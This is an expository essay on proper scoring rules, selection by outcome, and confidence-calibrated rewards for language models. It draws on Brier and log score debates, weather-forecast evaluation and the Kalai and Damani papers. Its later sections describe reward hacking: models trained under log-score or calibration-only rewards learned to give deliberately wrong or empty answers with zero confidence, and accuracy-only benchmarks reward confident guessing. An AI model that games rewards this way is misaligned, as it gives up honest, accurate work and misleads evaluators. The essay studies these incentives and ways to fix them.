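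The expected Brier penalty still falls if the investigation will settle whether Harry did it. Before the investigation, the expected penalty is 1 − (0.1² + 0.45² + 0.45²) = 0.585. The detective sees a 45% chance of learning that Harry is guilty, which would reduce the penalty to zero, and a 55% chance of clearing him, which would leave an expected penalty of 0.298. The expected penalty after the investigation is therefore 0.55 × 0.298 = 0.164. Clearing Harry raises the penalty only if Tom is guilty. If Dick is guilty, which the detective thinks is four and a half times as likely, clearing Harry lowers the penalty from 0.515 to 0.066.

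Lewis and Fallis accept that the expected penalty falls, but call this "beside the point". They want a measure of how inaccurate the detective's beliefs actually are, and they hold that ruling out a falsehood must reduce inaccuracy if the other credences keep their ratios. They point out that a proper rule isn't necessarily a sensible measure. A Brier score that gives almost all its weight to whether squirrels eat nuts is strictly proper, but it barely measures the accuracy of someone's other beliefs.

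They also extend the example to science. Suppose a researcher always finds the true hypothesis a third as credible as each false one, and eliminates the false ones one at a time. With n false hypotheses left, the Brier penalty is 9n(n + 1)/(3n + 1)². It rises from 1.03 with ten left to 1.10 with two and 1.125 with one, then drops to zero when the last is eliminated. Since researchers rarely eliminate every false alternative, their beliefs would seem to get steadily less accurate as they made progress.

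One reply is that good evidence sometimes misleads people. Five heads in a row from a fair coin will reasonably make someone suspect a bias, which makes their beliefs less accurate. Lewis and Fallis answer that the proof of Harry's innocence is infallible and doesn't favour Dick over Tom, so it isn't misleading in this way.

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, defends some scoring rules that the objection would exclude. According to Lewis and Fallis, he argues that concentrating credence on one false hypothesis makes beliefs less accurate, so the Brier score gives the right answer. They agree that concentration can matter, for instance if the credence in Dick rose to 0.9 while the credence in Tom stayed at 0.1. But they think it can't outweigh an elimination that raises the credences in Tom and Dick by the same factor. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*,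 calls Lewis and Fallis's conclusions "somewhat hasty".

The disagreement is about whether it is worse to be 82% sure that one innocent man is guilty than to be 45% sure of each of two innocent men. It is clearly worse for a detective who will arrest anyone above 80%, but it may not be worse for one who will keep investigating until a single suspect remains. Either way, the Brier score can still be used to elicit honest forecasts.

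The objection is also separate from the demand for pointwise ordering. The log score always improves when someone eliminates a falsehood in this way, but it ranks B above A in the cat example. Adding a penalty for errors to the Brier score gives pointwise ordering but doesn't help the detective, whose top choice is wrong both before and after clearing Harry.

### When some wrong answers are closer to the truth

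Dunn also objects that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, so eliminating a nearly true one may move credence to one much further from the truth. Lewis and Fallis agree that this can happen, but regard closeness to the truth as separate from accuracy. The objection also doesn't apply to the example of Tom, Dick and Harry, because Dick is no closer to being Tom than Harry is.

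In *Scoring in Context*, Douven argues that the right way to score depends on whether such differences exist. In his example, three colleagues give the following probabilities for a student's grade, and the student gets a C.

| Colleague | A | B | C | Brier penalty | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.185 |
| Emma | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.305 |
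| Frank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.225 |

David seems to have done better than Emma because he put more probability on the neighbouring grade. Under the Brier score they tie and Frank beats both, while under the log score all three tie. If A, B and C were candidates in an election, we would have no reason to prefer David's forecast to Emma's.

Douven proves that any rule that tries to remedy this by giving more weight to squared errors on hypotheses further from the truth is improper. With one such set of weights, David expects a penalty of 0.123 if he reports his probabilities honestly, but only 0.118 if he reports 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306 instead.

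The ranked probability score in the last column avoids this problem. It compares cumulative probabilities, such as the probability of a B or better, and is strictly proper. David's score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185, where 0.6 is his probability for a B or better.

Giving credit for closeness can conflict with pointwise ordering. Someone who gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 would have correctly favoured a C, but their ranked probability score would be 0.272, which is worse than David's. David favoured a B, but his better score seems reasonable because he was nearly certain that the student wouldn't get an A.

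Douven doesn't think scoring rules always have to be proper. If a television network compares weather forecasters by their past forecasts, its choice of rule can't change what they said. An improper rule can be harmless in that case, and also when people never learn how they will be scored.

### What a perfect medical model scores

In medicine, researchers use the Brier score to assess models that predict a patient's risk. *On Misconceptions about the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) discusses five common misreadings of the score, including the belief that a perfect model should score 0. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of returning to hospital within a month, and a model predicts exactly 20%. The penalty for this correct prediction, in the yes-or-no form, is 0.64 if the patient returns and 0.04 if not. To score 0, the model would have to predict 0% or 100% for every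 patient and always be right. Unless the outcomes are certain in advance, such a score suggests overfitting or an error in the data.

Hoessly simulated patients whose true risks were known and scored predictions that matched those risks exactly. When the risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the median score was 0.167. When they came from a model of osteoporosis, which affected 7% of people in the data, the median was 0.054. When they came from a model of smoking, which had a prevalence of 26%, it was 0.168.

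A model with a lower score can also be the worse one when the two models predict different outcomes or are tested on different patients. When Hoessly added 10 percentage points to every osteoporosis prediction, the median score was 0.064, still far better than the perfect smoking model's. Matching the overall frequency of the outcome doesn't solve this problem. In two simulated groups where half the patients had the outcome on average, inaccurate predictions for one group scored 0.179 and perfect predictions for the other scored 0.200.

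Even on the same patients, the ranking of two imperfect models may look wrong. If the true risk is 10%, a prediction of 0% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1, and a prediction of 25% has 0.1125. A doctor might still prefer the 25%, because a prediction of 0% rules out something that happens to one patient in ten. Propriety guarantees only that predicting the true 10%, which has an expected penalty of 0.09, beats both. The log score would rank the 25% above the 0%, which has an infinite expected penalty.

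Predictions with the same score can also differ in calibration, though some readers take a low score as evidence of good calibration. Hoessly compared predictions that were all 10 points too high with predictions that were 10 points too high or too low at random. With evenly spread risks, both had a median score of 0.176, but the first set overstated the average risk by 9.5 points and the second didn't overstate it at all. Detecting this requires comparing predicted risks with observed frequencies.

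A useful model can score about the same as one that gives every patient the average risk, and a reasonable model can score worse, though people often assume neither is possible. If a share y of patients have the outcome, predicting the average risk for everyone scores y − y². When patients' true risks are similar, a better model can improve on that score only slightly. For osteoporosis, predicting each patient's true risk improved the score by only about 0.01. In simulations with 300 patients and risks between 0 and 20%, predicting the true risks scored worse than predicting the average about 6% of the time.

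### When is pointwise ordering a reasonable demand?

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that the choice of a scoring rule depends on what one wants to reward. A teacher of future doctors may subtract marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing, while another teacher may want students to take risks. Some aims conflict with propriety. If the Brier score used cubes instead of squares, someone who thought an event had a probability of 0.7 would get the best expected score by reporting about 0.60, which might suit people who want to reward caution. Pointwise ordering doesn't conflict with propriety if the rule handles ties properly.

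Requiring every correct answer to outrank every wrong one is reasonable when a single score decides the outcome and only the top choice matters. If a contest awards a prize for identifying one picture, it would be hard to justify giving B the prize if B called a cat a dog. For a single pic, any large enough penalty for wrong answers produces the same ranking, with correct answers first and the Brier score ordering the answers within each group. The size of the penalty matters only when people average scores over several pictures, because it determines how much good calibration can make up for an error.

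The demand is less reasonable when people use the probabilities to make decisions. Suppose the three classes are diseases instead of animals, and the patient has the second. Missing this disease is worse than treating it unnecessarily, so a doctor treats it whenever its probability is above 40%. The doctor would correctly treat the patient based on B's forecast of 49%, even though B's top choice is wrong, but not based on A's forecast of 34%.

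## What goes wrong when cases are chosen by how they turned out?

Suppose every day of a year has a 0.8 chance of rain. Forecaster A says 0.8 each day, and forecaster B says 0.7. B will get a better Brier score than A only on the dry days, of which there will be about 73. Anyone who examined only those days would find that B scored better every time, and that a forecaster who ruled out rain would have scored better still.

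*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes what happens when people examine forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the public attributed superior foresight to economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If only disasters count, the Brier penalty for reporting a disaster probability of q is always (1 − q)². The best report is then 1, whatever the forecaster believes, because nobody checks the days when a predicted disaster didn't happen.

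### How weighting by outcome changes the best report

Ignoring the uneventful days is an extreme way of giving some outcomes more weight than others. In general, an evaluator might multiply a proper penalty s(q, y) by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. A forecaster who gives each outcome a probability p(y) then expects a penalty of

Σ p(y) × w(y) × s(q, y)

where Σ means adding up over the outcomes. Let W be the expected weight, Σ p(y) × w(y), and let r(y) = p(y) × w(y) / W. The values of r(y) add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the expected penalty equals

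W × Σ r(y) × s(q, y)

Apart from the constant W, this is the score that someone who believed r would expect under the original rule. That rule is proper, so the best report is the reweighted distribution r, not the true belief p. Lerch and colleagues credit this result to a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan.

Suppose a storm has a probability of 0.1 and storm days count nine times as much as other days. The reweighted probability is 0.1 × 9 / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.5. Under the Brier score, the weighted penalty averages 0.738 for an honest report of 0.1 and 0.45 for a report of 0.5. The weighted rule is improper because the honest report gets the higher average penalty.

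The same formula explains the flaw in Good Judgment Open's averaging, which in effect gave the early forecasts a weight of 1 if the event happened and 2/52 if it didn't. A forecaster who thought the probability was 0.1 therefore did best to report 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) draws a similar parallel between the forecaster's dilemma and questions about events that can happen at any time.

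People who would suffer more from a missed storm than from a false alarm don't need the forecaster to exaggerate. If a miss is nine times as bad for them as a false alarm, they should take precautions whenever the honest probability is above 10%.

### A perfect forecast can look worse than a biased one

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, with the unpredictable part contributing two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecast reported the predictable part. A second forecast always gave the long-run average, which was 0, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Their mean squared errors were:

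| Forecast | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The highest outcomes average about 2.06, mostly because the unpredictable part happened to be high, which no forecaster could have foreseen. The perfect forecasts for these cases average a third of that, about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's are about 1.1 too high. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes much more predictable, the perfect forecast did better even on the extreme cases.

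They found a similar reversal in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. One model had fixed coefficients and constant volatility, and a more flexible version let both change over time. To score the forecasts they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the ranked probability score from grades to quantities by adding up the Brier penalties at every possible threshold. For forecasts of the current quarter, the average penalties were:

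| Forecasts scored | Fixed model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, all quarters | 0.330 | 0.292 |
| Growth, lowest tenth | 0.654 | 0.659 |
| Inflation, all quarters | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Inflation, highest tenth | 0.214 | 0.236 |

A tenth of the data is only about 11 quarters, so chance could explain some of this, especially the tiny difference for growth. But selecting the quarters with high inflation also made all four models in the study seem to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

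Selecting extreme cases can also mislead people about who forecasts well. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's study of economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, which found that those who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking days?

Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts on occasions when record heat, cold or wind occurred, and concluded that AI models were worse than a physics-based model at forecasting these records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* and also found that ECMWF's physics-based model, HRES, generally did best. When they then used a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

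HRES missed 47% of the heat records, compared with 73% for Aurora, one of the AI models. But 65% of the heat records that HRES predicted didn't happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. HRES predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, while Aurora predicted fewer than half as many. An evaluation that included only days with records would leave out these false alarms.

The second comparison isn't neutral either. When a miss and a false alarm are equally far from the record on both sides, the weighted error penalises the false alarm three times as much. It also favours models trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, as many AI models are. Even an ideal forecast of this kind will look too cautious on record days. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that it will also fall further short when the record is broken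 by a larger margin, so this pattern doesn't show that AI models can't cope with unprecedented weather.

A fairer test compares probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) does this with ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible weather. For record heat three days ahead, two AI ensembles had Brier penalties 24% and 21% lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did.

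Wessel and colleagues also looked only at the records. Between 39% and 45% of them, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the better AI ensemble. A statistically adjusted version of the physics-based ensemble did just as well on this measure, at 9–16%, but its Brier penalty was only 14% lower than the original's. It predicted records too often, which can't be detected by counting only the records it missed.

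### How to study extremes without rewarding exaggeration

One sound method is to group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. It rained on about 80% of the days when A said 0.8, as it should have, but also on about 80% of the days when B said 0.7, so B's forecast was too low. Lerch and colleagues explain that an ideal forecast passes this check in every group, but can fail it when cases are grouped by outcome.

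Grouping cases by forecast works for checking calibration, but it can create bad incentives if it determines which cases count in a contest. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines an agency that compares two rainfall forecasting systems only when at least one of them predicts 20 mm or more. Suppose the first system predicts 5 mm, and the second system's developers know this and expect 15 mm on average. An honest forecast of 15 mm wouldn't count. If they forecast 20 mm instead, the case counts, and they expect to win it because 20 is closer to 15 than 5 is. If the agency instead counts only cases where the first system predicts at least 20 mm, that system's developers can avoid every comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

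The other sound method is to give more weight to certain questions, regardless of how they turn out. An agency that cares nine times as much about storms as about drizzle can multiply every score on the storm question by nine, including scores on calm days. This leaves the best report unchanged.

The threshold-weighted CRPS applies this idea to quantities. It adds up the Brier penalties only for thresholds in a range that the evaluator chose in advance, such as temperatures above the old record. Van Velthoven and colleagues give the example of a forecast centred on 41°C when the record is 40°C. If the temperature reaches only 38°C, the forecast is still penalised for the probability it put above 40°C. Under this kind of score, Lerch and colleagues' flexible economic model regained its lead, with average penalties of 0.052 against 0.062 for low growth and 0.018 against 0.026 for high inflation.

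These weighted scores ignore how forecasts differ below the threshold, and they work poorly when extreme events are very rare. If no event in the sample exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave such events the lowest probability always gets the best score, even if that probability was far too low. In simulations with 100 observations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores didn't consistently identify the better forecast more often than ordinary scores.

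### How many days does it take to see that A is better?

Using every day removes the selection, but luck still affects the result. A's advantage over B averages 0.01 a day, but it is 0.05 on a rainy day and −0.15 on a dry one. These values are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08, eight times the mean.

If the days are independent, the standard error of the average after n days is 0.08/√n. The expected advantage of 0.01 equals two standard errors after 256 days. Even then, A's observed lead has about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 500 days.

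The Diebold–Mariano test, which Lerch and colleagues use, is based on the same comparison. It divides the average difference in scores by an estimate of its standard error, allowing for dependence between days where necessary. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

### People judge decisions by their outcomes

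In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people hold bad luck against a decision-maker even when they know the odds. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated this and other decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating for the doctor's decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students saw both versions, and some said they had repeated their earlier rating, which probably reduced the difference.

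A later experiment used gambles, so that participants could not suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. Someone turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 on average if the person won and −6.5 if they lost. When the person took the certain $200 instead, the result of the rejected gamble still affected the average rating, which was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

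In the last of the five experiments, participants imagined another student choosing twice between an ordinary deck of cards and one with an unknown mix. A red card won money for both the student and the participant. The student chose the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones, but not after a red card, so a student who lost both times had decided better than one who won both times. Yet among participants told that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those told that the student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

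Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be relevant. If we don't know what a doctor knew, a death is some evidence that the risk was higher than it seemed. We can also learn from outcomes about the odds in similar cases. They designed their experiments to exclude these reasons by giving participants the same information the decision-maker had.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was larger than in the original study, though the two designs aren't directly comparable. No group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

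Most participants in the replication thought that the outcome should count, so they may not have been breaking their own standards. But even the 44 who said it shouldn't count gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. In the original experiment, seven of the eight students who were asked said that the outcome shouldn't count.

### Cases found by searching and cases drawn at random

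A critic who searches for bad-looking cases can show that they exist, but not how often they occur. Existence is enough to settle some claims, such as the Jacobian conjecture, which a single counterexample refutes. For other claims, frequency matters. Suppose two automatic graders have each marked 100,000 answers, and one gets 1 in 10 wrong while the other gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A critic could publish the same number of shocking examples from either.

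A random sample would distinguish them. In 300 answers chosen without regard to how they were marked, the first grader would make about 30 mistakes and the second would probably make none. Finding no mistakes in such a sample would be good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If a fault affects one answer in 10,000, about 97% of samples this size will miss it, so searching for mistakes is a much better way to find it.

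When a critic has searched for bad cases, we can estimate how common they are only if we know how many cases the critic examined and how the critic chose them. Ten mistakes among 10,000 randomly chosen answers suggest a rate of about one in a thousand, but if the critic chose answers they expected to confuse the grader, we can't infer the rate for ordinary answers. Wessel and colleagues make a similar point about case studies of individual storms and heatwaves, which can help us understand how a weather model behaves but may lead to conclusions that don't apply to other events.

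## Which rewards for language models pay for guessing or for deliberate errors?

Suppose a test gives a language model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know". This is a real flaw in the test, because guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. One such example is enough to prove the flaw, just as a scoring rule is improper if, for some belief, a dishonest response has a higher expected score than the honest one.

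Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state this as a general result. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to different responses being right, some response has a positive chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best choice. They argue that this helps explain why hallucinations (plausible falsehoods stated with confidence) survive later stages of training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations.

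Scoring by accuracy alone can also rank the worse model higher. If two models know the answers to the same 50 questions out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, the one that abstains on the others scores 50%. The one that guesses gets about five more right and 45 wrong, and scores about 55%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

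This proves that the incentive is wrong, but it doesn't show how much harm the incentive does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They contribute indirectly, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores.

### A penalty that sets the break-even point

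Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a target of 50%, the 10% guess has an expected score of −0.8. The guessing model's total falls to 55 − 45 = 10 points, while the cautious model's total stays at 50.

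An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. These are the original scores multiplied by 1 − t, with t then added to each.

Some American college entrance tests used to penalize wrong answers, so the new part of the proposal is telling the model what the penalty is. If the penalty is secret, a model that abstains when it is less than 50% confident will outscore one that abstains below 90% under some penalties and score lower under others. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust its threshold to match.

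In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against hallucination. A model answers a question twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. These are the average scores on SimpleQA without and with the check:

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
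| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy for every model, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the check raised every score. In the "no penalty" column, however, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so that column doesn't test the same check. The check would also have been favoured under a hidden penalty of 1, where it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

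### What benchmarks and critics have done since

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a benchmark of 6,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for penalising wrong guesses. The benchmark's main index gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the benchmark among those for factuality. Anthropic used the same scoring, which it called "net score", in its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

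The penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but third on the index with 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. GPT-5.5's accuracy and index score together imply that it got about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained on only about 6%.

The site also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions. Used alone, this measure has the opposite fault, because a model that never answers gets a perfect score of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the site at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 67%.

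*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for an error, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. The products receive the questions without the scoring rule, so the test measures how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden scoring has this advantage, because real users rarely specify a confidence target. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess…".

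A correct incentive also doesn't ensure that a model will learn from it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a rescaled version of the confidence-target reward, comparing four training variants with three runs of each. Making the penalty follow the stated target, training on each question at several targets, and comparing more responses at a time each produced no consistent gain. The training budget was small, at 504 questions.

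They had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of questions, the selector beat the filter but scored worse than always abstaining.

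### Could a model profit from answers that are surely wrong?

Instead of asking a model to abstain, one can ask it to answer and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence c:

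- A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)².
- A wrong answer earns −c².

Damani and colleagues raise the worry that a model could write nonsense and state a confidence of 0, which would avoid any Brier penalty and give a total reward of 0. A model that attempts a question with a 50% chance of success, and honestly reports that confidence, gets −0.25 whenever it fails. A critic could therefore collect many pairs in which nonsense outscored a serious attempt.

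As with the dry day, these pairs leave out the other outcome. The attempt earns 0.75 when it succeeds, so it averages 0.25. More generally, an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so an answer with probability p of being right, given with confidence p, has an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p²

If a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward under RLCR rises with p, the probability that its answer is right, so it always does best to give the most likely answer. Even a 10% guess has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with 0 for a deliberate error reported with zero confidence. RLCR therefore rewards guessing, but the expected reward is highest when the model accurately reports how likely the guess is to be right.

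*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows how this reward is related to confidence targets. Suppose a program releases an answer whenever its confidence c is at least the target t, and scores 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for withholding it. This is the earlier rule multiplied by 1 − t. Adding up the scores over every target from 0 to 1 gives c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the RLCR reward. Nonsense with a confidence of 0 therefore amounts to abstaining at every target, which scores 0.

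The result assumes that the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. If a model states c when its true chance is p, its expected reward is p² − (c − p)², which is negative when c is more than twice p. Such a model would get a higher reward by answering with nonsense and a confidence of 0, though it would do better still by keeping its answer and lowering its confidence to p. Models can be this overconfident when training starts. The untrained model in Damani and colleagues' main experiment was right 40% of the time but had a Brier penalty of 0.53, for an average reward of −0.13.

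### The log score makes deliberate errors pay

Now replace the Brier penalty with the log penalty, which is also strictly proper. An honest forecaster's expected log penalty is the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier | Expected reward with log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.225 |
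| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.193 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.575 |

With the log score, the expected reward is negative when a model's chance of being right is between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt, so the worry about deliberate errors is justified here. Below about 0.27, improving the chance of being right even lowers the expected reward.

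To see which scoring rules have this fault, suppose a right answer earns b points, and write s(p, 1) and s(p, 0) for the penalties on a stated confidence of p when the answer is right and wrong. If the chance of being right rises by a small amount d, the model gains b × d in points for correctness. Its expected penalty changes by d × (s(p, 1) − s(p, 0)), because success becomes slightly more likely and failure slightly less. Adjusting the stated confidence makes almost no further difference, since an honest report already minimises the expected penalty. A better chance therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as

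s(p, 1) − s(p, 0) ≤ b for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so b = 1 is just enough. For the log score, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. No value of b removes the fault completely, but a larger b limits it to questions the model is very unlikely to get right. With b = 5, deliberate errors score higher than honest attempts only when the chance of being right is below about 2%.

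Rearranged, the condition is that a right answer must never score below a wrong answer given with the same confidence. It applies to individual scores, so one bad-looking case can show that a reward violates it. With the log score and b = 1, a right answer given with 10% confidence earns 1 − 2.30 = −1.30, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence earns −0.11, so this reward discourages accuracy in at least some cases. The condition is weaker than pointwise ordering because it compares only answers given with the same confidence.

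Damani and colleagues describe the condition in terms of bounded scoring rules, but only the reward for a right answer needs a limit. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a hybrid reward that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The penalty for a confident error has no limit, but a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one with the same confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). This is highest at c = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward for an honest answer is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises from 0 when p is 0 to 0.15 when p is 0.5 and 0.67 when p is 0.9.

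### Do models learn to make deliberate errors?

Damani and colleagues built a small task to test which rewards lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Each puzzle has five options with unknown probabilities. The model sees up to five past draws and has to predict the next one. It can also answer −1, which is never right, with a confidence of 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 puzzles under each reward. With the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. With the log score, it answered −1 almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect.

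The researchers also tried rewarding calibration alone (b = 0). The expected reward is then −p(1 − p), so certain failure gets the same reward as certain success and is much easier to achieve. A model that had already learned to answer questions well began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the response that discussed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

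But the log version of RLCR didn't collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. The model still had an incentive to make deliberate errors, since a third of the training questions came with neither of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Damani and colleagues suggest that the data and the size of the model determine whether a model finds the exploit. Another difference is that the model could read about the −1 option in the puzzle instructions, whereas on HotpotQA it would have had to discover the exploit itself.

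### How well RLCR works

In the main HotpotQA experiment, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two relevant ones. One copy was rewarded only for correctness and was asked to state its confidence only during testing. The other was trained with the RLCR reward. The researchers trained a separate pair of models on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy.

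| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The model trained on correctness alone nearly always gave a confidence above 90%. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A second network trained to evaluate the answers did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, but it requires running two large models.

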